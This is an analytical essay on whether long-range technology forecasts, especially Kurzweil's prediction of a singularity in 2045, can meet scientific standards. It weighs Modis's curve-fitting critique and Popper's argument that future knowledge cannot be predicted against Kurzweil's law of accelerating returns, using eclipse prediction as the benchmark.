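# Whether long-range technology forecasts can meet scientific standards

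## What long-range forecasts claim and what science asks of a prediction

A long-range technology forecast is a claim about what technology will do, or when, ten or more years ahead. The best-known example is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that a "technological singularity", a time when technological change becomes so fast that it transforms human life, will arrive around 2045. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist Theodore Modis (2012) objected that Kurzweil and like-minded writers neglect ordinary scientific practice by failing to work from natural laws, define their terms precisely, verify their data or estimate their uncertainties. The question of whether these standards suit claims about the distant future applies equally to forecasts of energy, medicine and computing.

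### The word "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or undefined. Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in his memoir *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design machines better than itself, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used the term for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which he expected within thirty years. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, widened it to a period of rapid and irreversible change, which he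 dated to 2045. He has kept to that date, according to *The Prophet*, The New Republic's review of his later book *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

### Kinds of forecast

Writers on the singularity make at least four kinds of claim, and each kind can go wrong in its own way.

Some forecasts say when an event will happen. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. People can check a claim like that once the dates have passed, provided they can agree on whether the event has happened.

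Other forecasts extrapolate a trend. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. By Modis's account, the count for Intel's microprocessors doubled every two years for four decades from the early 1970s. Such a forecast need not mention any event, and when it fails, it fails gradually as the data drift away from the curve. Changing the rate can also save the forecast. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number would double every year, and later lengthened the interval to two years. It therefore matters a good deal whether the forecaster fixed the rate beforehand.

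A conditional forecast has the form "if X, then Y". Good's argument, for example, is that if someone builds a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task, an intelligence explosion will follow. The argument includes no date, but in a separate passage that Vinge quotes, Good judged it more probable than not that such a machine would exist within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, but that makes the conditional neither stronger nor weaker. To refute it, a critic would have to show that such a machine could exist without an intelligence explosion following, perhaps because each improvement in design is harder to find than the last.

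Other claims concern what is physically possible. *An overview of models of technological singularity*, by the philosopher Anders Sandberg, argues that growth that consumes matter and energy cannot stay exponential for ever, even with colonies in space. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume a civilisation can reach in a time *t* is at most 4πc³t³/3, where *c* is the speed of light. That volume grows with the cube of time, and any exponential eventually overtakes a cube. Physics also limits how much information a region can hold, to around 10⁴³ bits for a system of one kilogram and one metre. These claims rest on well-tested theory, but the limits are so high that they are almost no help in predicting dates.

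Kurzweil's forecast of a Singularity in 2045 combines several of these. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), an analysis by a research project on the future of AI, reconstructs the calculation. Kurzweil expects a thousand dollars to buy 10¹⁷ computations per second by the early 2030s. He expects the world to be spending about 10¹² dollars a year on computing by then, so a year's production will come to at least 10²⁶ computations per second, his estimate for all living human brains together. He places the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expects a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ computations per second and a year's production to be a billion times the human total.

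The hardware figures extrapolate a steep trend. Getting from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings, or one every five or six months, so the date depends on the growth rate continuing to rise. Even if the price trend holds, the hardware will lead to intelligence by that date only if researchers learn enough about the brain in time to write the software.

### What an eclipse prediction contains

The total solar eclipse of 12 August 2026 is a useful standard of comparison because a detailed forecast of it was made more than twelve years earlier. In February 2014, the NASA astronomer Fred Espenak tabulated where the Moon's shadow would fall at two-minute intervals in *Path of the Total Solar Eclipse of 2026 Aug 12*. He predicted that the longest darkness would last 2 minutes 18 seconds and occur off Iceland at about 17:45 Universal Time, inside a band 294 kilometres wide.

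The forecast was about a defined event. An eclipse is total at a place if the Moon covers the Sun's whole disk, and anyone standing there can see whether it does.

It also rested on a known law. A trend is a regularity observed so far, whereas a law gives the conditions under which a regularity must hold. Gravitation governs the motions of the Sun, Earth and Moon, so astronomers can predict eclipses without assuming that past patterns will continue. NASA's *Five Millennium Canon of Solar Eclipses*, which Espenak compiled with Jean Meeus, takes the Moon's position from a theory with 37,862 periodic terms. Astronomers have also checked the data behind such calculations by bouncing laser light off reflectors that the Apollo missions left on the Moon. The value that the *Canon* uses for the Moon's changing speed agrees well with those measurements from 1972 to 2001.

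Espenak also stated the error. His table leaves out the mountains and valleys along the Moon's edge, which can move the limits of the path by one to three kilometres and change the duration by one to three seconds.

Finally, other people could check the work. Espenak named the theories and constants he had used, so other experts could repeat the calculation, and the public could test the result with a watch. NASA's *August 12, 2026 Total Solar Eclipse* listed totality in Reykjavík from 5:48 to 5:49 p.m. and in León, Spain, from 8:28 to 8:30 p.m. On the day, ABC11's *Millions crowd Spanish cities to see country's first total solar eclipse* (2026) described sudden darkness over a wet crowd in Reykjavík and over cloudless towns in Spain. Williams (2026), in *See Stunning Images of the Total Solar Eclipse From Nat Geo Photographers*, put the longest totality near Iceland at 2 minutes 18 seconds.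 That matches the forecast to the second, though the magazine may well have copied the figure from the tables. The better evidence is that millions of people saw the darkness come on the predicted day and along the predicted path, so nobody needed to argue about whether it had happened.

Even this forecast relies partly on extrapolating a trend. To work out where on Earth the shadow will fall, astronomers need the Earth's rotation as well as the Moon's orbit, and the rotation is slowing irregularly. The accumulated difference between an ideal clock and the Earth's rotation is called ΔT. Espenak's *Accuracy of Eclipse Predictions* says that nobody can yet predict its shorter fluctuations, so astronomers extrapolate. This hardly mattered for 2026. NASA's *Eclipses During 2026* assumes a ΔT four seconds larger than Espenak did in 2014, which moves the path by about a sixtieth of a degree of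 longitude. The uncertainty is much larger over longer periods. EclipseWise gives a standard error of 612 seconds, or 2.6 degrees of longitude, for the year 2500, and 1,885 seconds, or 7.9 degrees, for the year 3000. Most of the long-range error in an eclipse path thus comes from extrapolating ΔT, and astronomers publish estimates of that error.

### Errors and tests

Statistical error comes from scatter in the data and usually shrinks as measurements accumulate. For example, NASA's *Polynomial Expressions for Delta T (ΔT)* (2009) notes that the scatter of the measurements gives an estimate of the uncertainty in ΔT between 1955 and 2005.

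Systematic error comes from a flaw in the data, the definition or the model, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. For example, the *Astronomical Almanac* listed the eclipse of 3 October 1986 as total, lasting three seconds, but it was annular, meaning that a broken ring of sunlight stayed visible around the Moon. The *Canon* traces the mistake to the almanac's figure for the Moon's radius, an average that included the mountains, although sunlight was passing through the valleys. Repeating the calculation with the same radius would have produced the same wrong answer. Choosing the wrong type of growth curve can cause a similar error in a technology forecast.

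A backtest applies a forecasting method to past data and compares its forecasts with what followed. For example, someone could fit a doubling time to transistor counts up to 1990 and check how well it predicts the count for 2000. The fit must not use the later data. Astronomers estimated ΔT for the centuries before the telescope by fitting curves to hundreds of old eclipse records, so a good match with those records does not independently test the curves.

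Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 percent chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them should occur. Judging calibration takes a long record of similar forecasts. Good's "more probable than not" forecast turned out wrong, but that doesn't show his odds were unsound, because even a well-calibrated forecaster who uses that phrase will be wrong fairly often.

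### Three patterns of growth

Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every period and has no upper limit. Logistic growth, whose graph is the S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. According to Modis, the rate of logistic growth is proportional to both the growth already accomplished and the growth that remains. In one of his examples, rabbits live in a fenced field. A few rabbits produce few young, a full field has no room for more, and the population grows fastest in between.

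In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises over time, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Sandberg describes economic models with this property, in which a larger population produces more inventions and better technology supports a larger population. Growth in knowledge is exponential when it is proportional to the existing stock of knowledge, and becomes hyperbolic when it is proportional to any power of that stock greater than one.

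The table follows a quantity that starts at 100 and at first grows by about 2 percent a year under each pattern.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling 1,000) | Hyperbolic (infinite in year 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 111 | 110 | 111 |
| 10 | 122 | 122 | 125 |
| 20 | 149 | 148 | 167 |
| 40 | 223 | 213 | 500 |
| 49 | 266 | 248 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 739 | 506 | no value |
| 200 | 5,460 | 904 | no value |

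In year 10 the largest value is less than 3 percent above the smallest, a gap too small to detect if measurements have errors of a few percent. By year 49 the hyperbolic quantity has grown fiftyfold, while the other two have less than tripled. The exponential and the S-curve take much longer to separate. Modis calculated the gap between an S-curve and the exponential it resembles in its earliest stage. The exponential is 15 percent higher when the S-curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, and twice as high when the S-curve is halfway to its ceiling. A forecaster with only early data therefore needs another reason to choose a curve, such as a theory of what drives the growth or what will stop it.

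An infinite value in a formula does not mean that anything in the world becomes infinite. Sandberg treats it as a possible sign of a change of regime, after which the model no longer applies. Kurzweil expects growth rates that are extreme but finite.

Writers disagree about how closely a technology forecast should have to resemble a scientific forecast, such as the prediction of an eclipse. Modis holds that scientific standards apply and that singularity forecasts fail them. Kurzweil and his defenders reply that these forecasts meet the standards because they rest on long series of data and a theory of why technology accelerates. More sceptical writers hold that no long-range forecast can meet them, because the future of technology depends on discoveries not yet made. Others regard forecasting as an inexact science that needs its own standards.

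## Modis's charge of pseudo-science and Kurzweil's defence

In 2005 Modis and four other members of the editorial board of *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* were asked to review Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. In his review, *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) accused Kurzweil and his followers of "some sort of para-science". He repeated much of the review word for word in a 2012 chapter, but changed the term to "pseudo-science". Both times he based the charge on the same four omissions: natural laws, precise definitions, verified data and estimated uncertainties.

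Modis objects to Kurzweil's methods rather than to the subject itself. He had studied the acceleration of change for years, using what he considered a strictly scientific approach, although the makers of the BBC programme *Horizon* found even his publications too speculative. He praised Kurzweil's book as an exhaustive compilation of the arguments, but admitted that he got fed up and stopped reading around page 150. He had presumably reached the calculation of the 2045 date, which is on pages 119 and 120 according to AI Impacts. He stopped well before the chapter in which Kurzweil answers critics, which begins on page 427, though he does discuss a passage from it on the limits of exponential growth.

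Modis objected that Kurzweil extrapolates mathematical functions without showing that any natural law compels the world to follow them. He also criticised loose definitions, such as that of the "knee", the point where an exponential supposedly turns explosive, which moves when the scale of the graph changes. Modis had himself collected the dates Kurzweil used for milestones in cosmic and human history, and knew they were weak. He objected that Kurzweil relied on these unverified dates and gave no uncertainties for them.

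### How well a curve fits

Modis's most technical complaint is about R², a number between 0 and 1 that Kurzweil prints beside his exponential fits. It measures how closely the data and the fitted curve rise and fall together. Modis pointed out that two straight lines, one nearly vertical and one nearly flat, have a perfect correlation of 1, even though the flat line would describe the steep one very poorly.

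The example is correct but somewhat unfair. The usual method of fitting a line, least squares, chooses the height and slope that bring the line as close as possible to the points, so it would never produce a flat line for steeply rising data. The more serious problem is that a high R² does not show that the curve has the right shape. The S-curve in the table above starts at 100 and has a ceiling of 1,000. If someone reads off its value every ten years from year 0 to year 100 and fits an exponential by drawing the best straight line through the logarithms, R² is 0.994. That looks like excellent evidence of exponential growth, although the quantity has passed half its ceiling by year 100. By year 200 the fitted exponential reaches about 2,800, three times the true value of 904.

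Modis recommended chi-square instead. For each data point, the analyst takes the gap between the measurement and the curve, squares it, and divides by the square of the expected measurement error. Chi-square is the sum of the results:

χ² = Σ (yᵢ − f(tᵢ))² / σᵢ²

Here yᵢ is the measurement at time tᵢ, f(tᵢ) is the height of the curve and σᵢ is the expected error. Dividing the sum by the degrees of freedom (the number of data points minus the number of constants adjusted to fit the curve) should give a value near 1 if the curve is right and the expected errors are realistic. A much larger value means the curve misses the data by more than those errors can explain.

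In the 2012 chapter, Modis applied this test to US GDP in constant dollars, whose growth Kurzweil had described as exponential. Chi-square was 1112 for a logistic curve and 3250 for an exponential. Modis concluded that GDP had almost reached the midpoint of an S-curve and that its growth rate would fall progressively from 2013.

The comparison does count against a constant growth rate. A logistic curve has one more adjustable constant than an exponential, the ceiling, so it can always fit at least as well, but one extra constant would not normally cut chi-square by two thirds. The comparison is much weaker evidence for a ceiling, because a growth rate that drifted down for some other reason would also favour the logistic. Modis gave only the chi-square totals, although in 2006 he had recommended chi-square per degree of freedom, and he did not state the errors he had assumed. Readers therefore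 cannot tell whether the logistic fits well, only that it fits better than the exponential.

### Straight lines on logarithmic paper

Kurzweil often criticises forecasters for what he calls the "intuitive linear view", the assumption that progress will continue at its present pace. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) recalled a Nobel laureate who said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they would take a century at the current rate of progress, but he believed that the rate was doubling every decade, so they would take only 25 years.

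Modis replied that Kurzweil makes the same mistake on a logarithmic scale, where extending a straight line is no safer. Modis holds that a pattern can support a forecast only if it represents a natural law that guarantees it will continue. He proposes logistic growth, which needs the same justification.

However, when Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that a thousand dollars could buy, the line curved upward even on a logarithmic scale. By his count, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He calls this double exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate grows exponentially.

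Modis suspected that the curvature comes from dividing one trend by another. Processor performance rises along one S-curve while processor cost falls along another, and the growth of their ratio can speed up for a while without being a double exponential. He is right about the algebra. If performance grows at a steady rate *a*, and the price falls along a downward S-curve whose steepest percentage rate of decline is *b*, then performance per dollar grows at about *a* at first, because the price hardly moves. As the price drops, the growth rate climbs towards *a* + *b* and levels off. Someone who saw only the climb could easily mistake it for permanent acceleration. Modis did not show that this had happened to computers, but later figures can help decide whether the acceleration lasted.

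### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil answers the charge that he neglects natural laws by citing his law of accelerating returns, which states that an evolutionary process speeds up because each stage provides better tools for making the next. For example, engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. In a second feedback, people spend more on developing a technology when it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the growth rate further. In the 2001 essay, he applied the law to biological evolution as well as to all of technology.

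Kurzweil also answered the objection that exponential growth always runs out of room, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat. He accepted that any particular method of computing follows an S-curve, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But he argued that as one method, or "paradigm", nears its limits, another takes over. His chart of 49 machines shows growth continuing through four changes of method, from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 census to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He considered the resources behind this growth "relatively unbounded" because they consist of the growing power of the tools themselves and the variety of human ingenuity and market conditions. He did not expect growth to approach the physical limits of matter and energy during this century, though he thought they would become an issue within a couple of centuries.

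The essay includes a small mathematical model, which is the closest he comes to deriving the law. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, and so both knowledge and computing power grow exponentially. He then adds spending on computers, N, which he assumes is also growing exponentially, so that dW/dt = c₂NV. The growth rate of knowledge now rises along with spending, and the result is a double exponential. (The solution printed in the essay is slightly wrong. Its exponent grows with the square of time, whereas the equations give an exponent that grows exponentially.)

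This is a real theory, and Modis underrated it when he called the double exponential an assumption as naive as extending a straight line. But it depends entirely on the two proportionalities, and Kurzweil tests neither. He has no separate measure of knowledge, and he compares the final curve with the same record of computing power that he used to choose the constants.

Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference. Suppose discoveries get harder to find, so that the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of computing power. With constant spending, knowledge then grows roughly as the square of time, far slower than any exponential. If spending grows exponentially, knowledge also grows exponentially, at twice the rate, and computing power follows a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Once spending levels off, the exponential growth ends. A long straight line could therefore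 come from diminishing returns and a rapidly growing budget just as well as from technology feeding its own growth in the way Kurzweil supposes.

Kurzweil's choice of examples is another weakness. The *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* called his chapter of logarithmic charts a wake-up call for people unused to thinking about exponential change. But the reviewer suspected that he had cherry-picked the charts, since he does not mention the many technologies that have violated the law. This omission is damaging for a law that is supposed to cover all technology. It matters less for the forecast of computing power, where Kurzweil has a century of data on the quantity he wants to predict.

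### From computing power to 2045

Kurzweil based the 2045 date on this growth and an estimate of the brain's computing capacity. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain and 2 × 10²⁶ for ten billion brains. He expected a thousand dollars to buy the capacity of one brain around 2023 and of the whole human race around 2049. By 2005 he had lowered his figure for the human race slightly, to 10²⁶, and moved the date for reaching it to the mid-2040s.

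Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's capacity is highly uncertain, but he points out that when a quantity grows exponentially, even a large error in the target shifts the date only a little. At one doubling a year, a hundredfold error in the target changes the date by six or seven years. This is the closest his calculation comes to an error estimate, and it partly answers Modis's complaint about uncertainties.

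An error in the growth rate is far more serious, and Kurzweil's later figures suggest that he made one. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings in roughly eighteen years, or one every sixteen months, a rate that he also gives himself. The formula he fitted to twentieth-century machines in 2001 was

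calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Between 2005 and 2023 this formula implies an increase of about 220,000 times, which is about twenty times the increase Kurzweil reports. The two series may measure computing power slightly differently, but the gap is large, and the growth rate has fallen when the formula required it to rise. The 2024 book describes the trend since 1939 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. So the double exponential, which Modis had doubted in 2006, did not continue.

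The slower rate undermines the hardware argument for 2045. The computing power a thousand dollars buys would have to double thirty times to rise from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per second, which would take forty years at sixteen months per doubling. If it reached 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s, as Kurzweil expected, it would reach 10²⁶ in the early 2070s.

Kurzweil nevertheless kept the date, along with his prediction that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. A machine passes if a judge conversing with it by text cannot tell it from a person. In an interview reported by the NZ Herald, he cited the long straight-line trend in computing power per dollar as the reason the Singularity was only twenty years away.

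Kurzweil's expectations for 2045 have become less extreme, or at least he describes them differently. In the earlier account, the machine intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. In the 2024 book, people connect their brains to computers and expand their own minds "millions-fold". That probably needs much less hardware, so the date may still be right, but for a smaller event. Kurzweil also states his law of accelerating returns more narrowly, writing that information technologies such as computing become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design.

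The hardware shortfall counts against Kurzweil's method of calculating the date, but it doesn't show that machine intelligence will come late. Kurzweil notes that several AI breakthroughs came sooner than experts expected. They came while hardware was improving more slowly than his formula implied. "Pseudo-science" is also too strong a word for this part of his work, because he published a formula and data that let others find the error.

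### The reply to Paul Allen

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made a similar objection in *Technology Review*. They wrote that the law of accelerating returns and similar laws "are not physical laws" but claims that past rates of progress can predict future ones, and that such claims "will work until they don't". *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, reproduces long extracts from the exchange.

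Allen and Greaves were more worried about software than hardware. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch. They thought that scientists had only begun to understand human cognition, and that research would have to accelerate massively to explain it by 2045.

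In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book, since he cited only the 2001 essay. On software, he answered that the brain must be simpler than it looks. The genome contains the brain's design in only tens of millions of bytes, yet the brain has about 100 trillion connections, so most of its structure must repeat. He estimated that the cortex contains around a billion similar pattern-recognising units. The genome's size limits how much information the design can contain, but it does not show how long researchers will take to discover that design. Kurzweil argued more convincingly that much of AI had progressed without great insight into how the brain works. Large language models have since acquired broad abilities in the same way, so Allen's doubts about understanding the brain are now a much weaker objection.

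Kurzweil answered the point about physical laws by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the gas as a whole obeys the laws of thermodynamics very precisely. He argued that individual technology projects are likewise unpredictable, while overall measures such as price-performance "follow remarkably predictable paths". He is right that a law need not describe the smallest parts of a system. If Allen and Greaves meant that only fundamental physics can support a forecast, they were asking for too much.

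The analogy is less convincing as a reason to trust this particular trend. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from a theory of its molecules. They know that collisions conserve energy and that the molecules move almost independently, so random differences average out. The relative size of the fluctuations shrinks with the square root of the number of molecules. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, so its fluctuations are less than one part in 10¹¹. Physicists can also tell from the theory when the simple gas law breaks down. If the gas becomes cold or dense enough, the attraction between molecules matters, and the gas may turn into a liquid.

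Technology has far fewer parts than a gas, and they are not independent. Engineers copy one another, buy from the same suppliers and depend on the same investors. They also know about the trend and can aim for it, which gas molecules cannot do. In his 2001 essay Kurzweil quoted Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who suggested that Moore's law might be just "a set of industry expectations and goals". If chipmakers plan their products to keep up with the curve, it will look smooth for as long as they can afford to do so. Kurzweil's best answer is that computing power was already growing exponentially decades before Gordon Moore described the trend in 1965, so the early growth cannot have come from people trying to meet his target.

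A forecast does not always need a theory of the parts. Life insurers can estimate how many of their customers will die next year without explaining each death. Their tables work because they cover many people and because conditions usually change slowly, though an epidemic can make them inaccurate by affecting many people at once. Kurzweil's century of data deserves weight for the same reason, especially over the next few years. It is a weaker guide to the 2040s because the methods of making computers and the money available for them may be quite different by then.

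Two parts of Kurzweil's account could explain trends in technology as molecular theory explains the behaviour of a gas. One is the feedback between knowledge and computing power, though he assumed its strength and did not measure it. The other is the succession of paradigms, which he used to answer the remark that such laws work until they don't. He accused Allen of confusing a single method with the longer trend. Vacuum tubes eventually stopped shrinking, he wrote, but as that limit approached, "research pressure grew for the next paradigm".

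Pressure leads people to look for a new method but does not guarantee that they will find one before the old one runs out. The four changes on Kurzweil's chart are a small sample, drawn from a technology already known to have succeeded. The pressure can also fade. Modis notes that buyers no longer want faster cars, and he suspects that demand for computing power will be satisfied long before computing power reaches the levels Kurzweil foresees. In 2001 Kurzweil expected the next paradigm to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, and he listed optical, DNA and quantum computing among the alternatives. Whether any of these would be ready in time depended on discoveries that nobody had yet made.

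## The argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Long before Kurzweil made his forecasts, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no scientific method can predict discoveries of this kind. He summarized his argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book attacking "historicism", his name for theories that claim to foretell the course of history from its laws or trends. Marx's forecast that capitalism must break down into socialism was a leading example.

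McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in five steps, which come to this:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Scientific methods cannot predict how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism depends on having such a theory, so it collapses.

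McDonough cites Thomas Malthus's forecast as one that failed in this way. Malthus expected population to outgrow the food supply and cause mass starvation, but he could not have known what later generations would learn about farming and population control.

The premises support a narrower conclusion than Popper drew. Knowledge can strongly influence history without affecting every part of it enough to spoil a forecast. Everyone who will be over sixty in 2060 is already alive, so demographers can estimate their number reasonably well, although a medical breakthrough or a war could upset the figure. Herbert Marcuse, reviewing the book in 1959 in *Historical Laws*, called Popper's announcement of a collapse "somehow premature". Whether someone can forecast the price of solar panels in 2040 depends on how much future discoveries will affect that price, and the forecaster doesn't need a theory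 of history that rivals physics.

### Why a predictor cannot foresee its own results

Popper thought it convincing in itself that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He also offered a formal proof that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

Suppose a computer will reach a certain result at noon tomorrow, and its owner wants it to predict that result today. The computer has to work through the steps that lead to the result. If it finishes today, it has reached the result early and nothing remains to predict, and if it doesn't finish, it has no prediction. It also can't get ahead by simulating itself, because a complete simulation would have to include the simulation, and so on without end. Popper extended this conclusion to societies, arguing that scientists who share their results form one large predictor,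 which cannot predict its own future knowledge either.

McDonough connects Popper's view with his belief that the world is more like a cloud than a clock, too disorderly for long-range prediction. But the proof does not depend on that belief, since it applies equally to a computer that follows fixed rules at every step.

The argument leaves a gap, because a predictor can know something about a result before reaching it. For example, someone about to multiply two six-digit numbers already knows that the answer will have eleven or twelve digits.

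### The invention of the wheel

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre retells an example of Popper's. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, and then realises that he has just invented the wheel by describing it, so nobody is going to invent it in the future.

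MacIntyre limited the point to radically new concepts. Jules Verne could write about flying machines because birds and machines were both familiar, and combining them took no radically new idea. MacIntyre also considered only predictions based on reasons, so a lucky guess is not a counterexample. He argued that before Alan Turing proved the theorem behind much of modern computing in the 1930s, nobody could rationally have predicted the proof, or therefore the later technology that depended on it. The claim about technology is doubtful, because an engineer in 1900 who had seen the calculators used in the 1890 census could have predicted much faster ones without anticipating Turing's theorem.

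MacIntyre also imagined a program that could pick out some of the unproved statements that mathematicians would prove within ten years. He argued that such a program was impossible because the logician Alonzo Church had shown that no procedure can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it has a proof. But Church's result doesn't rule out a program that is right about some statements, or right most of the time.

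### Predicting rates, costs and other people's discoveries

Another of MacIntyre's examples shows that his argument still allows a person to predict his own decision under some descriptions but not others. A chess player and his identical twin always make the same move in the same endgame position. When the player learns that his brother faced today's position yesterday, he can predict that he will make the same move as his brother, but not that he will move the knight.

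The same is true of inventions. The Stone Age forecaster could not describe a wheel without inventing it, but he could have predicted that people would soon drag heavy stones with half the effort. Forecasts of rates, costs and performance also predict a result without describing the inventions behind it. When Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, he did not need to know how engineers would make the later chips. Popper's proof does not rule out such forecasts, but it gives no reason to trust them either, since nobody can deduce that the necessary inventions will arrive on time. That evidence has to come from how well similar forecasts have performed, for example in backtests of cost trends.

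MacIntyre himself reported that forecasts of economic growth based on sophisticated theory had done worse than assuming that growth would match its average over the previous ten years. He meant this to embarrass economists, but it also shows that simple extrapolation can be informative when the theory is poor.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They rate trends in computing power as a highly robust signal of where AI is heading, and predictions of specific dates as a weak one. By "robust" they mean consistent and independent of other signals, and they do not claim to have measured the signal's accuracy. They note that computing power is necessary for more capable AI but not sufficient. Popper's argument therefore counts less against Kurzweil's hardware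 trend than against his date for the Singularity, which also depends on discoveries in software.

One person can sometimes predict another's discovery in full by having made it first, but this doesn't show that anyone can predict knowledge that nobody has yet. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the encryption method now called RSA, and the agency kept it secret. Three American researchers published the same method in 1977. Cocks could have described their discovery in detail before they made it, but only because he had already made it himself.

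### Trends, laws and prophecies

Popper accepted that history contains trends but denied that they are laws. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it, and he warned that a centuries-old pattern of population growth could change within a decade. He also doubted that anyone could find a law of development by studying a process that has happened only once. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, quotes him as saying that watching one caterpillar, however carefully, will not reveal that it will turn into a butterfly.

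Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is vulnerable to Popper's objection that observing a single case cannot establish a law, because it describes the whole of evolution and technology, of which there is only one known case. Forecasts of individual technologies are less vulnerable. Hundreds of technologies have grown, become cheaper and sometimes stalled, so a forecaster can compare a new one with the old, much as people who have seen other caterpillars can predict that a new one will become a butterfly.

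Popper also distinguished conditional predictions from prophecies. A Mises Institute article on his argument describes scientific predictions as having the form "if you want A, do B", which anyone can test by doing B. A prophecy just states that A will happen. Popper accepted that economists can make conditional predictions, and McDonough's example is the effect of a precisely specified tax cut over the next twelve months. By this standard, Kurzweil's forecast of a Singularity in 2045 is a prophecy, while Good's intelligence explosion is a conditional prediction, though people can't readily test it.

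An eclipse forecast states unconditionally that something will happen, and it is fully scientific. Popper addressed this case in Amsterdam in 1948, arguing that scientists can derive long-range prophecies from conditional laws only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The solar system comes close to meeting these conditions, but modern society does not. The Marxist writer George Novack objected in *Understanding History* that the purpose of social science, like that of natural science, is to foresee events so that people can act effectively. This purpose explains why people want such forecasts, but it does not show that society meets Popper's conditions.

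### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast about people can change their behavior, unlike an eclipse table, which has no effect on the Moon. Popper named this the "Oedipus effect", after the Greek legend in which Oedipus kills his father as a result of the prophecy that he would. A forecast can help cause the event it predicts, as in the legend, or help prevent it. In an example from *The Poverty of Historicism*, a forecaster announces that share prices will rise for three days and then fall. Investors sell on the third day to avoid the loss, so prices fall a day early and the forecast is wrong. McDonough finds the same problem in Marx, because capitalists could learn from his books which weaknesses to repair to prevent a revolution.

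Technology forecasts more often push events towards the predicted outcome. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts of AI attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. Moore's law became partly self-fulfilling in this way. A forecast that helps cause the outcome it predicts is still correct, but its success is poor evidence that the forecaster had found a law.

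Public forecasts can be accurate despite the Oedipus effect. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954, using election polls, that a forecaster who knows how people will react can sometimes allow for the reaction. Suppose that a technology arrives sooner if people expect it sooner, and that a published forecast of *p* years leads to its arrival after 12 + 0.4*p* years. A forecast of ten years would lead to arrival in sixteen, and a forecast of thirty years would lead to arrival in twenty-four, but a forecast of twenty years would be exactly right. With Popper's investors, there may be no accurate forecast to publish, because each date the forecaster names gives them a reason to sell the day before. For a technology decades away, nobody knows how a forecast would change the arrival date.

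### Probabilities for events without precedent

A forecaster can accept this argument and offer a probability instead of a definite prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that giving a probability does not solve the problem when the event is unlike anything before it. They were writing about estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Some people cite these estimates as a reason to restrict AI development.

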